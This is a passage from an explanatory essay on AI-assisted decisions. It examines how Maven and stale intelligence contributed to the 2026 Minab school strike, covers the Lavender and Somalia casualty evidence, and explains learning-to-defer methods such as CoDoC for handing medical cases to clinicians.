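A judge who sees a risk score considers one defendant at a time and can read the case file for information that the score leaves out. Military staff who approve targets may have much less time for each decision. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and a US military database still listed the building as part of the base. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

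US forces were using the Maven Smart System, software that gathers intelligence and suggests targets. Officials have given different accounts of whether Maven contributed to the mistake. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most public information about the error comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### How a target gets from a database to a strike

*When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike, lists the six phases of targeting in US doctrine. The right-hand column below combines descriptions of Maven from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

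| Phase | What staff do | What Maven can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | Set the aims and limits of the campaign | – |
| 2. Target development | Confirm that a site is a lawful military target and give it a priority | Put the data on one map, label objects in images, suggest and rank targets |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Work out which weapons suit the target | Compare the available forces by time, distance and fuel |
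| 4. Commander's decision | Approve the target and assign forces | Show the commander the options |
| 5. Planning and execution | Carry out the strike | Pass on the order |
| 6. Assessment | Find out what the strike did | Show surveillance of the site, use damage reports to draw up new target lists |

A naval base doesn't move, so staff can choose it as a target years before any strike. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), such a site would normally go on a list that the US has compiled over decades. US Central Command, which is in charge of the Iran war, maintains the list, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers check each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

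The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplies much of the underlying information, including a code for what each building is. Intelligence officers are supposed to update old information with newer satellite images, The New York Times (2026) reported. Another procedure, target vetting, checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, describes it as optional. Under the laws of war, however, anyone who plans an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian, as Just Security explains.

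Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video, which the military was collecting faster than analysts could watch it. The data company Palantir built the current platform. In 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 sources, including satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target, and a person confirms or rejects the label. A language model (Anthropic's Claude at the start of the war) helps users search documents and find patterns among thousands of detections. The user can select a target, choose from a ranked list of forces that could strike it, and order the strike in the same program.

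Maven saves a lot of labour. CSIS cites an assessment of army exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team that had more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that over 100,000 military personnel were using the system by September 2026. But much of the time Maven saves is time people used to spend handling the data themselves. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a book by the journalist Katrina Manson in which an officer describes agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

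### How the school stayed on the list

The school building was once part of the IRGC base. Using satellite images, The New York Times found that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers had also been removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and the walls painted blue and pink.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and a government watchdog pointed out long-standing deficiencies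 in 2020.

Before the attack, senior commanders also bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a report for CNN. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds, also from CNN's reporting, that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and called for staff to re-verify old intelligence.

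EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), summarising Bloomberg's September investigation, reports that military records still labeled the site an IRGC facility and that Maven recommended it among the sites to attack on the first day. No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site. Erfan's newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), which also relies on Bloomberg, reports that staff cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

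The missiles hit between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., when 170 to 264 pupils were at school. Just Security writes that three missiles struck the compound. After the first, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to fetch them. The second missile hit that room. A UN fact-finding mission counted only two missiles.

Reported death tolls also differ. According to EconoTimes, the UN mission counted 157 deaths, including 123 children. Just Security gives at least 165, and Iranian officials told reporters in March that at least 175 people had died. Cohen cites the highest figure, from Iranian state media, of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people in all.

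### Human error or overreliance on AI

Early reports mostly cleared the software. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they considered a common human error in war. Investigators had examined whether AI models or data programs were to blame. A week later, sources told Albergotti that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while a fixed base would have come from the old list.

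In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) recounts that officials involved in the review described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI. According to the summaries, some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it didn't do for Minab. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

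Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

Both accounts trace the mistake to an old label that people had failed to correct. The September findings are consistent with what officials said in March, that people were at fault, because trusting software too much is also a human error. But the findings do contradict the idea that AI had nothing to do with it. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven recommended the site, and Maven's presence led some staff to check less carefully. No one has reported evidence that the strike would have been avoided without Maven. Headlines saying that the Pentagon "blames AI" are exaggerated, because the review also listed old intelligence and staff cuts, and the Pentagon hasn't publicly endorsed any of these findings.

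The official US position has changed little. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but by late September the military had not formally accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he said that old intelligence or a US mistake was possible, but that he doubted there could be a conclusive report. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to hold back the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covered the plan. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

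### Why software cannot see that a label is old

Suppose a database lists two buildings as IRGC naval facilities. One is still a barracks, and the other became a school ten years ago. Both entries give the same type, owner and military importance, and their different coordinates don't show what either building is for. A program that ranks targets from these entries will rank the school as highly as the barracks. If 98% of such entries are correct, a well-calibrated program will be 98% confident in both entries.

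The argument about identical internal pictures also applies here, except that this record was once accurate and became wrong when the building changed. A correct rule, such as "IRGC naval facilities are military targets", can still select a school if the record is out of date.

The age of an entry can give some warning. In an invented database of 1,000 targets, 10 are no longer military:

| | Entries | No longer military | Share wrong |
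|---|---|---|---|
| Checked within the past year | 600 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Not checked for longer | 400 | 9 | 2.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

If every old entry triggers an alert, 391 of the 400 alerts will concern real military sites, and staff can't tell from the alerts alone which nine entries are wrong. A commander in a hurry may therefore dismiss them all. But the alerts do show staff which entries to check. If comparing one entry with a recent satellite image takes half an hour, 20 people could check all 400 in a ten-hour day and might find nine of the ten mistakes.

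If CNN's sources are right, the error was not strictly a blind spot of the target-development platform, because the platform did mark the Minab entry as doubtful, though only with the same kind of alert it gave other old entries. Commanders approved the target anyway. It isn't clear whether staff who worked from Maven's recommendations saw the same alerts in Maven.

Besides the database entry, Maven brought together satellite images and many other sources, and the school had been visible from above for about a decade. The school was also online, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. As with the white dog, the system didn't use the available evidence. A program that compared the label with any of it could have raised a specific warning.

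Newer imagery alone might not have prevented the error. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the target was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019. Erfan writes that an image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. If both dates are right, the imagery was recent enough to show a school, and the failure was that nobody compared it with the target's label.

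Most of the evidence therefore points to problems with the data and the organisation. The label was out of date, and the analyst's note and the alerts had given the military at least two chances to correct it. The military also had fewer people whose job was to protect civilians. The same kind of failure happened long before Maven. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site.

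A learned system can add the impression of a second opinion. An officer who sees a building both in the database and among Maven's recommendations may think two independent sources agree, even if Maven got the label from the database. Just Security warns that software may pass on an old classification while making it look like the result of new analysis.

### Why wars produce few known errors

Outsiders could reconstruct the Minab strike because it killed so many children, and because videos, satellite images and missile fragments were public. Most strikes leave much less evidence. A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, at least if a doctor recognised it, but an army may never learn who was in a building it destroyed. It also rarely finds out whether the people and places it decided not to attack were military. This is a severe form of the selective-labels problem in bail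 decisions.

The usual checks after a strike can also miss a wrong label. The first stages of a damage assessment establish, among other things, whether the missile hit and damaged the intended target. US forces meant to hit the building in Minab, so the strike succeeded by that measure. A third stage reviews all the relevant intelligence. According to Cohen, analysts almost always carry it out after a noteworthy strike, but by early July nobody had ordered it for Minab. An official said a separate, independent investigation was meant to replace it. Central Command restricted access to what that investigation learned from interviews, so most people still selecting targets in Iran could not use it to avoid similar mistakes.

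The numbers also depend on which claims of harm officials accept. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a survivor, Barakat, who lost an arm and said that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A count based on official findings would treat this as a correct detection followed by a successful strike. If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in it.

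The published accuracy figures for Maven have the same limitation. They measure how well it recognises objects such as trucks, not how often a truck or a building is a lawful target, so even perfect recognition of buildings would not have protected the school in Minab. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has changed since then.

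US Africa Command stopped sharing its casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). The Pentagon has also stopped publishing reports from its weapons-testing office, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Outside pressure can still lead the Pentagon to acknowledge civilian deaths. In a report required by Congress, it accepted in August 2026 that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed over 140 civilians. Airwars, a monitoring group, had already documented the campaign strike by strike, according to its article *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

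### Lavender and the 10% error rate

An error rate did become public for an Israeli system called Lavender. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published Yuval Abraham's investigation, *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had learned from data about known militants and scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

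According to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and concluded that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army approved the system for general use. With a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 marked people would not have been militants. If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could be roughly 7% to 13% because of chance alone, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people.

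Other sources of uncertainty are harder to express as a range. The staff could only compare Lavender's suspects with other Israeli intelligence, so the check would repeat any mistake in that intelligence. The officers also said the army lowered the score needed for an attack when it wanted more targets. If the scores work at all, people with lower scores are less likely to be militants, so the true error rate may then have been higher than in the sample. The 10% also doesn't count relatives and neighbours who died in attacks on a suspect's home, or militants Lavender missed.

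One officer said that once the army had approved the system, he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the suspect was a man. The armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. A civilian man would pass this check, so it could not catch the most important errors. The officers said these included men who had the same name as a militant and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. The phone is another case of stale data, because the link between the number and the militant had once been correct and nothing in the phone's record showed that someone else now carried it.

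The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine independently whether each target met the legal criteria. The officers' accounts are detailed and mostly consistent, but outsiders can't verify either version without the army's records. If the officers are right, the 10% is best understood as how often Lavender disagreed with other intelligence in one early sample.

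### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Another approach is to compare civilian deaths before and after a system arrives. Maven reached US forces in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson's book. Shabibi used Airwars' records to compare the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

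| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 additional deaths came from the rise in deaths per strike.

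The comparison can't show how much of either change was due to Maven. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the requirement that strikes there be made only with near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes alone could explain both more strikes and more deaths per strike.

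Maven may also have had little influence at first. Kraus, citing Manson's book, reports that special-operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it could help them spot people and vehicles, although more than half of its detections were wrong. Some of the strikes in the right-hand column therefore probably did not use Maven. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

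Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this but don't rule out a benefit. With looser rules and no Maven, the number of deaths might have been higher or lower than 79. To separate the effect of Maven from that of the rules, researchers would need to know which strikes used the software and compare them with similar strikes made without it under the same rules.

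### Can AI reduce civilian harm?

People who worked on Maven argue that better software would have prevented some well-known mistakes. Maven was not used in the 2021 US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. One member of the Maven team, whom Kraus quotes, claimed that the civilians would have lived if opposition at Google, an early partner in the project, had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Another had seen US forces attack friendly troops by mistake in 2011, and believed that an algorithm would have recognised them. Nobody has tested either claim, but the argument is reasonable, because software can search far more images and documents than people can. Albergotti makes the same argument about Minab, where a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

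Even an accurate system can lead to more mistakes if it makes strikes easier to carry out. Suppose staff without AI prepare 100 targets a day and get two wrong. If a new system halves their error rate but lets them prepare 1,000 targets a day, they get ten wrong. A tenfold increase in targets is realistic, since CSIS estimates that US forces could strike ten times as many targets on the first day of the Iran war as they could have without Maven. According to Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), these systems don't address whether the extra strikes end the war sooner.

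After Minab, the US military decided to use more AI to check targets. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes how Palantir has begun to emphasise civilian protection when promoting its products.

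These checks address the failure at Minab, where the label conflicted with images and public listings. They would be less useful for a building whose use changed last month, or for a clinic with no outside sign or website. They could also make people less careful. Staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale data before it did so, and now that it does, they may take the absence of a flag as proof that a target is sound. At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses raised the broader concern that a person's approval may not be enough to ensure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

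This example uses invented figures to show when the new checks would help. Of 1,000 targets, 10 are no longer military, and careful reviewers catch half of the mistakes they see.

| | Software catches | People catch | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful people, no software check | – | 5 | 5 |
| Software catches 80%, people stay careful | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Software catches 80%, people stop checking | 8 | 0 | 2 |
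| Software catches 40%, people stop checking | 4 | 0 | 6 |

A good automatic check is worth having even if people come to depend on it, but a poor one can leave more mistakes than before. The public doesn't know which row applies to Maven. The military could measure what share of outdated entries the software catches by adding some to a test copy of the database and counting how many it flags. It could measure what share people catch by giving the same entries to reviewers with and without the software.

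Maven still can't correct the official database. If it flags a school that the database lists as a base, a person has to change the entry. Otherwise the mistake remains for the next user, as it did after the analyst's note in 2019.

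## CoDoC and the rules for handing a case to a person

Military staff had to approve the targets that Maven recommended, sometimes with little time to check them. A system can instead decide the cases it handles well and pass the rest to a person, who can then spend longer on each. Google researchers built CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) to do this for medical scans. It learns from past cases when a hospital should accept an AI model's reading of a scan and when a clinician should read it instead.

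### When to ask a person

Under Chow's rule, the simplest rule for deferral, a system should defer a case to a person if the expected harm from the machine's error is greater than the expected harm from the person's error plus the burden of consulting them.

Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs £1,000, a doctor's review costs £50, and the doctor is wrong 5% of the time. Deferring a case then costs £50 + 5% × £1,000 = £100 on average. The machine's expected cost is £1,000 times its chance of being wrong, so it should answer if it is at least 90% confident and otherwise defer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a version in which an error costs 1, deferring costs a fixed amount *c*, and the machine answers only if its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. In the example above, *c* is £100 / £1,000 = 0.1.

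A higher confidence threshold leaves the model with fewer cases and a lower error rate on them. In this invented example, a calibrated model is 99% confident in 1,000 cases, 90% confident in 600 and 70% confident in 400. The person is right 85% of the time at every confidence level.

| Rule | Cases the model keeps | Model's errors | Person's errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer nothing | 2,000 | 190 (9.5%) | 0 | 190 |
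| Defer below 80% confidence | 1,600 | 70 (4.4%) | 60 | 130 |
| Defer below 95% confidence | 1,000 | 10 (1.0%) | 150 | 160 |
| Defer everything | 0 | – | 300 | 300 |

The model's error rate falls as the threshold rises, but total error is lowest in the second row. Raising the threshold further sends the person 600 cases that the model would have got right more often than the person would. A developer can therefore make a poor rule look good by reporting accuracy only on the cases the model decided.

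### Learning to defer

People are better at some cases than others, and a single threshold on the machine's confidence ignores this. In learning to defer, the training data include the person's past decisions as well as the right answers. For each case, *x* is the recorded information, *h*(*x*) the machine's answer, *m* the person's answer and *y* the truth. Mozannar and Sontag define the loss, the quantity that training should make as small as possible, as

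- 1[*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] if the machine decides
- 1[*m* ≠ *y*] if the person decides

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Adding this up over all cases gives the number of mistakes that the machine and the person make between them. The best possible rule is to defer whenever the person's chance of being right, given *x*, is at least as high as the machine's.

This count is hard to minimise directly. Training usually works by adjusting a model's internal numbers slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. A slight adjustment rarely changes any answer, so the count usually stays the same and doesn't show which direction is better.

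Mozannar and Sontag replace the count with a smooth function that treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides 100% between the ordinary answers and deferral. If *s*(*y*) is the share it gives to the right answer and *s*(defer) the share it gives to deferral, the substitute loss is

−log *s*(*y*) − 1[*m* = *y*] log *s*(defer)

The first term shrinks as the right answer's share grows. The second applies only to cases that the person got right, and shrinks as deferral's share grows. Mozannar and Sontag prove that if a sufficiently flexible model minimises the expected value of this loss, it makes the same decisions as the best possible rule.

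For example, suppose a scan has a 70% chance of being benign and a 30% chance of being malignant, and a radiologist would read it correctly 80% of the time. Dividing each figure by their sum, 1.8, gives ideal shares of 39% for benign, 17% for malignant and 44% for deferral. Deferral has the largest share, so the scan goes to the radiologist.

The shares are less useful for estimating how reliable the radiologist is. Dividing the deferral share by the rest, 44/56, gives the correct 80%. But if an imperfectly trained model gives deferral 60%, the same calculation, 60/40, gives an impossible 150%. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that the method's estimates of expert correctness were not calibrated and might not be valid probabilities. They propose training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each option, which produces calibrated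 estimates.

Training the model together with the deferral rule can also change which cases the model handles well. Mozannar and Sontag give the example of a simple model and two groups of cases, with an expert who is always right about the larger group. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. A model trained with the expert's decisions can leave the larger group to the expert and be fitted only to the smaller one. It would do worse if tested alone, but the model and expert together make fewer mistakes.

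### Conformal prediction sets

Hospitals often can't retrain a commercial model, but they can still measure its uncertainty with conformal prediction. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, use this to decide which cases to defer. They score a separate set of cases with known answers, giving higher scores when the model assigned a lower probability to the right answer. For a 90% guarantee, they choose a cut-off that about 90% of these scores fall below. The prediction set for a new case contains every answer whose score is within the cut-off. If the set contains one answer, the system accepts it. If it contains several, the case goes to the expert with the best record of telling those answers apart. The guarantee assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can violate this.

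### How CoDoC chooses which scans to defer

CoDoC also works with a model that the hospital can't change. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. To train it, a hospital supplies the AI model's score for each past case, from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), along with the clinician's reading and whether the patient had the disease, as established by a biopsy, for example. CoDoC never receives the image, and for a new patient it uses only the score.

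From the past cases, CoDoC estimates how accurate the AI and the clinician are at each score. A simplified version with invented figures might look like this:

| AI model's score | AI right | Clinician right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 99% | 97% | AI |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 75% | 88% | Clinician |
| Above 0.6 | 92% | 85% | AI |

The real system uses continuous curves instead of three bands. It also treats patients with and without the disease separately, so that a hospital can choose how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. Subtracting one curve from the other gives the "advantage function", and CoDoC defers to the clinician wherever the clinician has the advantage.

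Because cancers are rare, many deferral ranges may fit a small set of past cases equally well. CoDoC smooths the curves before comparing them, which leaves a single range. On large datasets, this performed almost the same as searching for the best thresholds directly, but on a small American dataset it gave better results on new cases.

### Results for mammograms and tuberculosis

The largest mammography test used records of 25,856 women from two English screening centres. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. In Britain two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on American mammograms, which one radiologist reads, and on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a method flags, and specificity is the share of people without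 it whom the method clears.

| Test and method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms: human readers | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| UK mammograms: AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| UK mammograms: CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| UK mammograms: CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| US mammograms: radiologist | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| US mammograms: AI alone | 86.7% | 70.0% |
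| US mammograms: CoDoC | 96.7% | 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis: radiologists | 89.4% | 62.4% |
| Tuberculosis: AI alone (one of five products) | 89.7% | 62.7% |
| Tuberculosis: CoDoC with that product | 89.2% | 67.7% |

With the first UK setting, CoDoC would have found about 14 more cancers than the human readers and raised about 250 more false alarms. The study counts this as an improvement without a loss of specificity because its test allowed specificity to drop by up to five percentage points. With the second setting, CoDoC would have found more cancers than the human readers and raised fewer false alarms. The study reports 25% fewer false alarms, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%. Deferral also reduced human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7.

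The American result looks more impressive but is less certain, because the test set contained only about 30 cancers. A sensitivity of 96.7% means that CoDoC missed one of them.

For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5–15% with three of the five commercial products, without missing significantly more cases. It did not improve the other two, which were much better than the radiologists. To find out whether a different deferral rule could have helped, the researchers allowed CoDoC up to ten separate deferral ranges and let it learn them from the test answers. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on the two products. Deferral based on confidence helps only if the person is more accurate than the machine in some range of scores.

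CoDoC did help with women over 70, although it never saw patients' ages. The AI model cleared healthy women in this group significantly less often than the human reader did. CoDoC deferred more of their cases to the human reader and recovered much of the lost accuracy. Since it uses only the AI model's score, these women's scores must have fallen in the deferral range more often than other women's.

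The deferral range also depends on where the hospital is. The AI model was less accurate at an American screening centre that had supplied none of its training data. CoDoC still outperformed both the model and the radiologists there, but only after the researchers trained CoDoC on local cases.

All these tests used past records. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the research "purely theoretical". The calculations assume that a radiologist would read a deferred scan the same way as before. But a radiologist who sees only deferred scans has a different workload, and knowing that the AI model abstained might affect the reading.

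Google published CoDoC's code so that others could test it. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applied a similar idea to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most severe stage, and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Dividing the cases between them reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by 74–92%. The MASAI trial has since tested another way of using AI scores to divide the work, among women attending breast screening at the time.

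### Why confidence cannot route the hidden group

These methods can miss a group of cases where the model is usually wrong. The invented model gives 90% confidence to all of its 1,000 answers. It gets 60 of the 950 ordinary cases wrong, and 40 of the 50 cases in a group that no column in the data records. If it defers only when its confidence is below 85%, it defers nothing, and no person reviews the 40 errors. A person who is right 85% of the time would make only 7 or 8 errors on those 50 cases.

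| Rule | Errors in ordinary cases | Errors in the group | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer nothing | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Defer everything | 142.5 | 7.5 | 150 |
| Defer only the group | 60 | 7.5 | 67.5 |

No threshold can produce the result in the third row, because every case has the same confidence. A threshold above 90% defers every case and adds 50 errors. CoDoC would defer none, because at this confidence the model is right 90% of the time and the person 85%. A conformal predictor with an 85% guarantee would also defer none, because it would give every case a set with one answer. The women over 70 were easier to help because their scores were different.

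Sending the right 50 cases to the person requires a feature that marks the group, such as a column for medical history, and some cases from the group with known answers. A random sample of 200 cases with known answers would include only about ten from the group.

A system that learns to defer would also need the person's decisions on some of these cases, to estimate that the person is right 85% of the time. If there are only two possible answers, a retrained model could use the feature to reverse its answers for the group and be right 80% of the time, but the person would still do slightly better.

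The person may already know the missing history from talking to the patient. But the deferral rule must be applied before the person sees the case, so this knowledge helps only with the cases that reach the person.

Another option is to obtain the missing fact. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose both which expert should handle a case and what extra information that expert should get. For a given expert, the information is worth obtaining if the expected reduction in harm from errors outweighs the effort or expense of getting it. The same comparison works for a question that would identify the hidden group. Asking all 1,000 patients about their history and deferring the 50 it identifies would prevent about 32 errors. Leaving aside the effort and expense of the 50 reviews, this is worthwhile if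 preventing one error justifies asking about 31 questions. But a system can learn how useful the question is only from records where someone has already asked it.

### Limited time and changing skill

After a hospital starts using a deferral system, it may never learn about errors in the cases the system decides itself, which is another form of selective labels. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study this problem for language models whose answers can be deferred to a limited number of experts. Nobody checks the answers the system accepts, and the correct answer to a deferred case arrives only after the case has waited for an expert.

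They extend Chow's rule by adding a penalty for time spent in the queue. In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. The experts finish a case in 35% of rounds, so even a case that joins an empty queue waits about two rounds on average. This wait adds about 0.06, which brings the penalty for deferring to 0.31. The system should therefore never defer a case that it has more than about a 69% chance of getting right. When the queue is longer, it should defer even less.

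The system must also learn how accurate the language model is at each level of confidence. The researchers measured confidence by how well 20 of the model's answers to the same question agreed. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. A rule that treated the level of agreement as the chance of being right led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss on these questions as the best rule that learned from reviews.

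The learning rules that worked well treat the language model as unreliable at first, so they defer often and collect labels. They defer less as evidence of its accuracy builds up. A rule that used the average result so far did worse, because a few lucky answers could make it stop deferring before it had enough evidence. But all these rules learn only one accuracy for each level of confidence, so they would correctly estimate 90% for the 1,000 invented cases and still miss the group. The researchers also assume that the experts are always right.

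Experts make mistakes, and may make more when they are tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. If an AI model is 80% likely to be right about a case, it makes sense to defer to an expert who is right 85% of the time, but not if the expert's accuracy falls to 75% a few hours later.

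The system estimates a person's current accuracy from whether their recent decisions were right. It has this information only for cases that it deferred to the person and that somebody later verified. In tests on everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech, it made fewer mistakes overall than a standard system that did not account for changes over time. The experts in these tests were simulated, although for the everyday images the changes in accuracy came from real people's records.

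### Biases in human decisions

Learning to defer also depends on the quality of the records. Doctors can miss a disease, such as sepsis, and the records may then list those patients as healthy. In these cases *m* equals *y*, so the loss counts the doctors as right, along with any model that repeats their mistake. Neither keeping nor deferring these cases then appears to cause errors.

Even if the records are correct, deferral can change how well people decide. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. Only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all scans, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. Sending rare, difficult cases to a person can be sensible, but the person then sees a very different mix of cases than the past records contain.

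To measure the effect on people, the researchers asked 226 online participants to classify 150 deferred pictures of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, and varied the share of each type.

| Share of smooth galaxies in the set | Accuracy on smooth galaxies |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 62% |

Participants were also less accurate on non-smooth galaxies when most of the pictures were of that type. This is possibly because people expect a more even mix, so after giving the same answer many times in a row, they may doubt themselves and switch to the wrong one. In the two uneven groups, switches after longer runs were more likely to be wrong. Earlier research on airport security and breast screening found instead that people miss the rare type.

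The participants were not experts and got no feedback, so the effect may differ in size for radiologists. But the result gives reason to doubt the standard assumption that a person's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on which other cases the system defers. A hospital could check this by mixing in ordinary scans with known answers and measuring accuracy again after deferral begins.

### Language models that can answer, ask or defer

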